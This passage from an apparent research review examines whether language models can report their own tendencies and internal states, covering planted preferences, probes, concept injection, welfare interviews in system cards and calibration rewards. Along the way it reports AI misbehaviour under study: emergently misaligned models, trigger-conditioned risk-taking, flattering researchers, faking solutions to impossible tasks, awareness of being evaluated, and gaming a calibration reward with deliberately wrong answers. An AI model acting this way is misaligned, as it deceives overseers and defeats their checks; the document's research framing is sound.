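The strong results come from behaviour that closely resembles the original question. A model that prefers one charity to another needs little further reasoning to tell a user which one to support. Forecasting how often it would drop a correct answer is harder, because the model has to predict how a conversation will affect it. Blandfort and Pawar also point out that studies of stated preferences lack a comparison with other models. If most models like the same recipients, one model's preferences would predict another's advice, and a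 correlation of 0.98 could reflect preferences that most models share.

Later work also suggests that consistent preferences don't guarantee matching behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between religions, animals, countries and policies, and a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. The study still reports a gap between these preferences and what the models did.

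## Can a model report the strength of a tendency that was trained into it?

A model's description of its ordinary habits can be hard to check, because the researcher has to estimate the true rate from noisy trials and the model may have read descriptions of similar AI systems. Fine-tuning a tendency into the model avoids much of this difficulty. The researcher chooses the tendency's direction and strength, then trains the model only on examples of the behaviour. The examples never name the tendency, so a model that reports it correctly can't be repeating a description. If the researcher picks the tendency at random, knowing how AI systems usually behave doesn't help the model guess it.

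### Preferences with known weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their first experiment had five steps:

1. They made up 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators.
2. An agent's options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100.
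3. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The agent always takes the option with the higher weighted total, but the weights never appear in the text.
4. They had the models make 50 new choices for each agent, each in a separate conversation, and worked out which weights the models were actually using (the learned weights).
5. In ten further conversations per agent, they showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100. The model had to leave out the choice itself. They averaged the ten reports.

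Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for ceiling height and −100 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these. On a scale from 0 (the lowest value an attribute can take) to 1 (the highest), condo A has 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.7 for floor area, and condo B has 0.5 and 0.2. A scores 60 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.7 = −16, and B scores 60 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.2 = 10. Macbeth therefore chooses B, the smaller condo with the lower ceiling, which few people would have guessed.

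Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression to recover the learned weights. It works like the Bradley–Terry model from the section on pairwise choices, except that each option's score is the weighted sum of its attributes, so fitting the regression to the choices gives a weight for each attribute.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
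| Learned weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The separate conversations matter because a model that could see its own choices could work out the weights from them. The untrained models' reports hardly matched the learned weights, which suggests that the trained model did not guess part of those weights from common sense. It could have done so if fine-tuning had left some original preferences in place, such as a liking for large condos, but then the untrained models' reports should have matched too.

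A correlation of about 0.5 is far from perfect, though some of the mismatch is probably noise, since 50 choices give only rough estimates of the five weights. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result for people in comparable tests is about 0.80. Correlation does not measure calibration.

A model can learn a tendency without learning to report its strength accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and saved copies during training. An early copy of Qwen3-32B already chose much as intended, with a correlation of 0.82 between planted and learned weights, but its reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.25. In a later copy, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately. The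 reports of the 4B and 8B models correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

### Risk, insecure code and self-rated harm

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have broader tendencies, such as preferring risky options or writing insecure code. They found that the models could often describe these tendencies without having seen a description of them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments with open models. Some of their questions asked for a rating, either from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking) or from 0 (extremely insecure code) to 100 (completely secure). The models' answers matched the trained tendency in 100% of cases for risk and 85% for insecure code. In a game where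 the model tries to get a person to say a secret word, the figures were 66% for one word and 56% for another.

These percentages combine ratings with one-word answers and measure only how often the answers fit the tendency, so they can't show whether a model's rating of 90 for its appetite for risk should have been 70. To test that, researchers would have to train the same tendency into models at several strengths (a later section covers an experiment of this kind with biased coins).

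*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) provides some evidence about whether models can report the strength of a trained tendency. The researchers used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then realigned the same models by fine-tuning them on correct answers or secure code.

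Each model answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and only the most harmful reply to each prompt counts toward its harm score. The self-rating is the average of four methods. The model chose between "harmless" and "harmful", rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with statements, placed itself on a scale from 0 (completely harmless) to 10 (completely harmful), and answered under a rule that harmless agents speak one language and harmful agents another. All figures in the table run from 0 to 1, and each cell lists the original, misaligned and realigned model in that order.

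| Model | Training data | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
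| GPT-4.1 nano | Code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

Self-ratings rose with misalignment in all six cases, and the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm across all 15 versions was 0.79.

It is harder to judge whether the self-ratings moved by the right amount, because a self-rating of 0.64 next to a measured 0.80 isn't necessarily too low. But it is possible to compare how much of each increase remained after realignment. In the nano model trained on trivia, measured harm had risen by 0.66 and was still 0.53 above its starting point, so 80% of the increase remained, compared with only 19% of the increase in its self-rating. For the mini model trained on trivia, the figures were 85% and 44%. A developer relying on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well realignment had worked on both models. The mini model trained on code rated itself slightly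 more harmful after realignment, although its measured harm had fallen.

The correlation of 0.79 also depends on comparing very different models. Among the six realigned versions, the averages in the table give a rank correlation of only about 0.4, and six models are too few to make that figure reliable. The self-descriptions of misaligned trivia models also varied with the question format. They were most harmful when the models had to choose a word and least harmful when they had to give a number.

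### Access to the tendency, or a changed self-description?

A correct report doesn't show that the model has any access to the planted tendency. Fine-tuning on risky choices might separately make the model choose riskily and make it call itself risk-seeking. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, because the report is correct without depending on the state it describes. Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility about their own results, and both Plunkett and colleagues and Vaugrante and colleagues concede they can't exclude it.

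Another explanation, between these two, is that a single change inside the network drives both the behaviour and the self-description. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this in Gemma 3 12B. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed, to give the model a preference for risky or safe choices. The adapter changed the network's activity along nearly the same direction whatever the text, including a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to play safe, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The researchers then trained a single direction from scratch and added it to the activity of an otherwise unchanged model, a technique called steering. This produced the right self-descriptions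 at least as often as the adapter did.

If the concept of risk is active all the time, a model will tend to pick the riskier lottery, and it will also tend to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. It can give that answer without inspecting its tendency to pick riskier lotteries. Bozoukov and colleagues' results fit this account. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using the risk direction on the coding questions produced the planted self-description only about 20% of the time. Each tendency seems to produce its own self-description, without a general ability to report tendencies being involved.

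Lindsey reads the steering result more favourably, as a sign that such reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The report does depend on the added direction, so the tendency and the report of it can't be entirely separate effects of training. But a model with an overactive concept of risk might describe anyone as risk-seeking. A generic-agent control could check whether its ratings of other AI systems rise as much as its rating of itself. The attribute-weight experiment has a related weakness, since the model answers as Macbeth and may have learned a fact about Macbeth's taste in condos.

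#### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choices and reports use the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. One adapter in each pair was added to the early Qwen3-32B copy, which reported badly, and the other to the later copy, which reported well. Both adapters chose well. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and measured the similarity of the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

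The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In a second test, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task they recovered. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

The position of the planted information in the network also mattered. Qwen3-14B processes text through 40 layers in sequence. The model couldn't report its preferences when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers didn't help. They suspect that the layers that put preferences into words are in the middle of the network and can only use information stored in earlier layers.

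This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices can share a cause. It doesn't yet give a reliable test for a single model, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. It also doesn't show whether a model looks up its preference or whether the same stored information simply shapes both its reports and its choices.

#### Changing behaviour directly

A more demanding test is to change a tendency without further training and see whether the report follows. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this by steering four open models while they played two gambling games or filled in two questionnaires. They compared directions from several sources with random directions:

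| Source of the direction | Clear effect on behaviour | Effect on self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or general personality | 0 of 40 tests | Clear in 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own riskier and safer choices | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 11 of 16 tests | Clear in 24 of 32 tests |

The instructions seem to be an exception, but about two-thirds of their effect on behaviour disappeared once the researchers removed surface cues, such as a push towards larger quantities. The researchers could also make a model act more riskily while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse, by combining one direction that moved behaviour with one that moved self-ratings. This worked 69% to 89% of the time.

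The self-ratings mostly didn't change when behaviour did. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough for planted risk preferences, but the directions may capture different things. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on many kinds of scenario, which favours a general concept of risk. The directions from Kocielnik and colleagues' games kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they probably captured something closer to "turn over more cards". Kocielnik and colleagues' models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Atkinson and colleagues' small models couldn't report planted preferences either. The same test would be more informative on a larger model, especially with several steering strengths and questions about other agents.

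Morris and Plunkett know of only one kind of experiment that rules out causal bypassing. In it, researchers insert a concept into the network's activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. The next section covers reports of internal states.

### Why ordinary tendencies may be harder to report

Models report planted tendencies much better than the ordinary ones that Blandfort and Pawar tested, where forecasts from a description had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour. But planting may not explain most of that gap. Plunkett and colleagues also had their models choose for 100 agents that hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning, and then report the weights they had used. The reported weights correlated with the weights used at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, not far below the correlations for planted weights.

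However, a model can use common-sense ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would buy both to choose and to report on its choices. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that their untrained models, most of which reported better than chance, did this. A fair comparison would check whether another model's reports fit a model's choices as well as the model's own reports do.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, compared planted and existing behaviours more directly. They trained an adapter that makes a model describe its unusual behaviours in words, without ratings, and tested it on two behaviours, flattering feedback for Anthropic researchers and faked solutions to impossible programming problems. With the adapter, the model named these behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were new to it, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already present in the model used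 to train the adapter. The adapter may have learned to make the model report changes from its starting point, which would make it less sensitive to behaviours that were already there.

Without the adapter, models of every size in a related test named their planted behaviours less than 10% of the time. That is far below the success rates for risk and insecure code, perhaps because a question such as "How secure is the code you write?" already includes the property the model has to assess.

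*The Quine Test* (2026) found a similar contrast with written self-descriptions. When a model's preferences came from an explicit policy, another model that read its self-description made nearly the same choices. When the preferences were native to the model, the reader's choices didn't match as closely. But a policy that someone has already put into words is easy to describe, and the study doesn't establish why the descriptions of native preferences failed.

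Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe their ordinary behaviour poorly because neither pretraining nor preference training rewards them for keeping track of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Plunkett and colleagues' first experiment didn't reward accurate reports either. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest that a rate across many situations isn't present in the network at any one moment, which fits the results for trained-in tendencies better. Fine-tuning only on risky choices can leave one concept active in every conversation, including one where someone asks for a rating. How often a model gives in to pushback depends on the subject and the user, so there may be no single concept for the model to draw on.

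An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained models to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared. The models followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but they were worse at reporting that they had a trigger than the original model, which had none. Betley and colleagues had more success with a similar test, so models don't always fail at this. The failure still matters for safety evaluators, because a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances is more like the model with a trigger than the one that always takes risks.

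## Do ratings of internal states track anything inside the model?

Ratings of internal states have no answer key or count to check them against, so researchers compare them with activity inside the network. In the most detailed comparison so far, the ratings contained little information about the model's state before the question and were more closely related to the state the question produced.

### How a probe works

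Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, called its activity. A probe for happiness multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, Martorell and Bianchi had models answer 20 to 24 neutral questions, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The weights come from the difference between the average activity in the happy answers and in the sad ones.

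Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged 3 and 1 in the happy answers and 1 and 2 in the sad ones. The weights are the differences, +2 and −1. A new reply whose numbers are 2.5 and 1 gets a reading of 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. A reply with 1.5 and 2 gets a reading of 1, which means it is less happy by this measure. Real layers have more than a thousand numbers. Martorell and Bianchi also divided each difference by how much that number varied, so that a few very variable numbers wouldn't dominate the reading.

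A probe can separate happy texts from sad ones even if the model makes no use of the direction it measures. Steering tests whether the direction has any effect by shifting the model's activity along it. For example, adding half of the weights to the second reply's activity changes it from 1.5 and 2 to 2.5 and 1.5, which raises the probe's reading from 1 to 3.5. If the model then writes more happily, the direction helps to cause happy writing. Martorell and Bianchi steered replies towards and away from each of four states, and another model judged which reply in each pair expressed the state better. The judge chose correctly 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state, compared with 50% for guessing.

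The probes therefore capture how happy a reply sounds, and the models use that information when they write. This doesn't show that the happiness is the model's own. Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which emotion probes responded to the emotions of any character in a text. They argue this hardly affects their conclusion, because a rating that doesn't even match the mood of the model's latest reply is a poor measure of that mood.

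### Ratings before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Each had 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty conversations covered everyday topics such as houseplants, and 40 covered situations chosen to evoke a particular state, such as another rejected job application. After every reply, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. They recorded expected ratings, which contain no sampling noise.

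They took one probe reading over the model's latest reply, before the rating question, and another as the model began to answer it. The earlier reading is more useful for learning how the conversation has affected the model. Eight models and four states make 32 combinations.

| | Reading before the question | Reading after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which ratings and readings clearly rose and fell together | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
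| Share of the variation in ratings that the readings explained in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

These shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.37. With bell-shaped data, the higher-rated of two random moments also has the higher probe reading about 55% of the time at a correlation of 0.14 and about 62% at 0.37, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures describe only the combinations with a detectable link.

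Happiness gave the most consistent results, with a weak positive link between ratings and earlier readings in all eight models. For interest, the link was clearly negative in two models.

The 13.6% may also be too high. The network computes its rating from the same activity that the later probe reads, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this.

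Average ratings rose over the conversations, while the earlier probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. A researcher who relied on the ratings alone would have concluded that the models were becoming happier. The probes might be less accurate late in a conversation, because Martorell and Bianchi built them from single replies.

#### How the question changes the state

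Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect of the question by comparing the reading after it with the reading at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation. The two differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the readings just as far, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings. All the questions required a bare number, which may partly explain the shift.

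The question also changed the order of the moments, so it didn't just raise every reading by the same amount. Readings at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but this fell to 0.12 when one of the two readings followed a question about the model's state. The model could in principle recover its previous state from the earlier text, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it did.

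#### What moves the ratings

Steering a model's activity towards the state it was rating moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. On average, ratings differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between steering down and steering up, depending on the state.

As a control, they steered the two smallest LLaMA models along 20 random directions. In four of the eight combinations, the probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones. In the other four, at least one random direction had an equal or larger effect, so some of the effect of steering may come from disturbing the network in general.

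The ratings were also not very specific to the state being rated. A happiness rating should be more closely linked with the happiness probe than with the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. Using the readings after the question, Martorell and Bianchi found that a rating had its strongest link with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with about 8 expected by chance. A more sensitive test did find that ratings were linked slightly more closely with their own probes. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, however, the link between the happiness rating and the interest probe was 0.77, while its link with the happiness probe was only 0.10.

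The four probes' readings were nearly unrelated on average, so the probes don't simply measure the same thing. But the four ratings tended to rise and fall together (an average correlation of 0.23). This could happen if the model based each rating on a general impression of the conversation, whichever state it was asked to rate.

Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The models' self-ratings were linked almost as strongly to their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as to their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). For focus, the link with the user ratings was stronger. Like the generic-agent control for forecasts of behaviour, this suggests that much of a self-rating isn't about the model itself.

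#### Which kinds of accuracy the study can test

The study doesn't test calibration, because probe readings have arbitrary units. It tests whether ratings and probe readings put different moments in the same order, for one state in one model at a time. The agreement was weak for happiness and mostly weaker for the other states. The study can't test whether a model that rates its interest at 7 and its happiness at 5 is more interested than happy, because the two probes have different units. It can't compare models for the same reason, since each model has its own probes.

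The study covers only models of up to 27 billion weights, which the researchers compressed to save computing power. It also used one wording per state and didn't let the models reason before answering. Among these models, larger ones distinguished better between themselves and the user, and their ratings of the four states were less alike. But their ratings didn't match the earlier probe readings any better and weren't more specific to the right probe. The leading commercial models might do better, but the study gives no particular reason to expect that.

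### Can models notice changes to their own activity?

Experiments with inserted concepts are more encouraging, although they don't test ratings. Lindsey calls the method concept injection. In one test, he took the model's activity on a text written in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the difference to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

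Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength, and other models succeeded less often.

These reports depend on a change the researcher made inside the network, so a model can't produce them reliably by repeating what it has read about AI systems. The experiment supports the model's reports that a thought was present and what it was about, but not its reports of how strong the thought was, which are the closest to a graded rating. Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments.

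In addition to the three conditions described earlier, Lindsey requires that an introspective report involve some recognition of the state. If a researcher stimulates the concept of love and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may simply have made that word more likely. Asking whether the model notices anything unusual is a better test because "yes" doesn't directly express the concept. The steered happiness ratings don't demonstrate recognition, since activity associated with happiness could make a high number more likely without it.

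#### Simpler explanations

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models could produce the injection results without monitoring their own activity. In Lindsey's experiment, the injection is the only unusual thing that happens, so a model that only detects that something is odd will answer correctly. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

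Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B initially gave results like Claude's, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But they also reported injections in many of the trials with the strange prompt. When Singh and colleagues let them choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activity and no manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might be able to tell the two apart.

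A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a rating. Earlier researchers had measured how strongly a model's activity pointed in a chosen direction for each of many sentences, then split the sentences into high and low groups. After seeing labelled examples, models could often say which group a new sentence belonged to, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their own activity. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the network's representation of the words before any layer had processed them. When they replaced a meaningful direction with an arbitrary one, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common answer.

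Happiness ratings could be accurate for the same reason. A conversation about a rejected job application may lower both the probe reading and the rating, even if the model bases its rating only on the text. Any reader of the conversation could then rate the model's mood about as well as the model does.

#### How a report comes about

Two later studies avoid some of these problems by keeping the text fixed and asking the model where a change took place. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the affected word or answer "none".

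| Model | Correct word when there was an injection | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so they would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. One group of 32 heads affects whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two later heads help select the word. When they reset the first group to its normal activity, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still had information about the location.

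If ratings depend on a similar arrangement, a model might rate its distress at 0 because something blocks the report, even though the information is present. Nobody has shown that these heads affect ratings of mood, however. Zou and colleagues also reject part of the criticism by Singh and colleagues. They count detecting an anomaly inside the network as a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the anomaly and doesn't just translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means.

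In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with a probe's at different stages of training. They disturbed the model's activity at one of nine sentences and asked it which one, so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
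| Released base model, disturbance six layers later | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Even before any training, the probe found the right sentence 37% of the time. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the disturbance leaves a trace that is very easy to find, so a model can report the disturbance's location without broad access to its own workings. Their results also show that a model can contain information without being able to report it, so a poor match between ratings and probes doesn't prove that the probes are wrong.

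In all these tasks, the model reports whether or where something changed. A test of graded reports would inject a concept at several strengths and check whether the model's rating of the concept's strength rises with the injected strength. Steering happiness up and down is a simple version of that test, and in Martorell and Bianchi's study the ratings usually moved in the same direction as the steering.

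### Self-rated sentiment in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes its welfare assessments in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany major Claude releases. For Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 interviewed the model about its circumstances, holding around 25 interviews on each of 41 questions and varying its style and follow-up questions. When a topic was potentially negative for Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.7 asked it to rate its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

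| Measure | Mythos 5.1 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment | 4.41 | Opus 4.8: 4.38; Mythos Preview: 4.43; Opus 5: 4.66 |
| Difference in sentiment between positively and negatively leading interviewers | 0.69 | Opus 5: 0.58; Mythos 5: 0.85 |

Another model rated the consistency of Mythos 5.1's answers across interviews at an average of 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position each time. In three further interviews, researchers gave Mythos 5.1 internal documents about its development, and it rated its situation 5 out of 7 each time.

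Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's ratings as robust to leading interviewers, but they differed by 0.69 between two deliberately biased interviewers. That difference is larger than the average rating's distance from neutral (0.41) and more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the four averages in the table (0.28). This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the main average comes from many varied interviews. Still, a slight difference in the interviewers' tone could change the order of the models.

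Results from different cards may not be comparable either. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model rated itself "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases. If "mildly negative" is a 3 out of 7, its other ratings would have to average about 5.5 to produce the 4.43 average that the September card gives for the same model. The questions or the interviews probably changed between the two cards.

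These ratings also differ from the happiness ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study because they express the model's view of a topic, such as being retired or being unable to end conversations. That view could be well considered even if the model had no mood. It is hard to say what activity inside the network these ratings should match.

Anthropic has used emotion probes alongside the interviews. The Mythos Preview card, for example, includes probe readings on questions about the model's circumstances. Martorell and Bianchi report that Anthropic compared self-rated sentiment with emotion probes in the Mythos 5 card and found at most moderate correlations. Those readings came after the question, so they may reflect the state that the question produced. The welfare chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card has no section on emotion probes, so its sentiment ratings lack this check.

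#### Doubts about the ratings

In 93.9% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 raised the possibility that it answers positively only because of its training, and in 89.8% it called its reports unreliable because its introspective abilities are weak. Anthropic suggests that the training data may contain discussions of how training could make such reports invalid, and it doesn't take the model's doubts as a sign of advanced self-awareness. If the model learned these doubts from its training data, they are no better evidence about its inner workings than its positive ratings are.

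Anthropic also states that character, tone, welfare and the model's awareness of being tested may all affect the results, and that it can't yet separate them. Awareness of testing is a particular concern because Martorell and Bianchi note that models give more socially desirable questionnaire answers when they can infer that they are being assessed. The problem may be growing, as Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the newest Claude models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the welfare results for Mythos 5.2 contained few surprises.

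Mowshowitz has repeatedly criticized how Anthropic interprets these assessments. Opus 5 had the best welfare results of any recent Claude model, but his post *Claude Opus 5* (2026) argues that the model mainly looks like the best test taker. His *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026) warns that relying on self-reports and emotion probes could lead a developer to improve those measures instead of welfare itself. If that happened, the probes would no longer be an independent check on the ratings.

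Research on persona installation makes this criticism plausible, because post-training does seem to teach models to describe themselves more warmly. Anthropic's own tests can't rule it out, because a model with a stock answer would do well on both the consistency test and the test with leading interviewers. But a learned answer may still be true, and accurate reports of a stable attitude would also be highly consistent.

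#### Comparing ratings with choices

Researchers can also compare what a model says about its welfare with what it chooses. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found reliable correlations between models' stated preferences and their behaviour, though more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. But the models' answers to a welfare questionnaire changed when the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether their methods measure welfare at all.

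Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between models' self-ratings and their choices. When Mythos 5.1 had to choose between improving its own welfare and being helpful, it chose its welfare 25% of the time, compared with 41% for Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 had rated its circumstances more positively. If both measures simply reflected how content a model is, Opus 5 should have chosen its welfare less often. With only two models, this could easily be a coincidence, and a model may also turn down an improvement because it puts users first.

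## Which training signals improve stated confidence, and what do models learn from them?

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately because a program with an answer key can score it automatically. Happiness ratings, by contrast, have no reliable standard for scoring. Confidence training usually improves both calibration and ordering, but a badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

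### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given answer, the reward is the same whether the model says it is 60% or 100% confident, so training doesn't favour either number. The reward also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

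Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same AUROC, and the same ECE because its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 37 points. On six other question collections, the training raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, again matching a model that is always 100% confident.

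### Rewards that make honesty pay

The table shows the average penalty for different stated confidences under three rules when an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The squared rule is the Brier score, and the linear rule uses the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. The logarithmic rule uses −ln(confidence) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − confidence) for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Squared (Brier) | Linear | Logarithmic |
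|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | 0.42 | **0.61** |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | **0.30** | infinite |

For example, if an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the model states 0.7, the expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The squared (Brier) and logarithmic penalties are proper, which means their expected values are smallest when the model states the true chance. The expected linear penalty in this example is smallest when the model states 1. A model trained on the linear penalty would learn to say 100% whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% otherwise.

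If p is the true chance of being right, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − p) + (stated confidence − p)².

The first part depends only on the answer. The second is the penalty for misstating confidence, which here is 0.04 for saying 0.5 and 0.09 for saying 1.

### How models can game a calibration reward

The model usually chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If the Brier penalty is the only training signal, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives no penalty because it is perfectly calibrated.

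Damani and colleagues fix this by adding one point for a correct answer. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is always highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49, one with a 50% chance averages 0.25, and a deliberately wrong one still gets 0.

The same bonus doesn't always fix the logarithmic rule. At p = 0.5, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the reward for a deliberately wrong answer. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

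Damani and colleagues prove a general condition: the bonus for a correct answer must cover any amount by which its penalty exceeds that of a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Under the Brier rule, the difference at confidence q is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference has no upper limit, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without bound as the stated confidence approaches 0.

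#### Gaming on real questions

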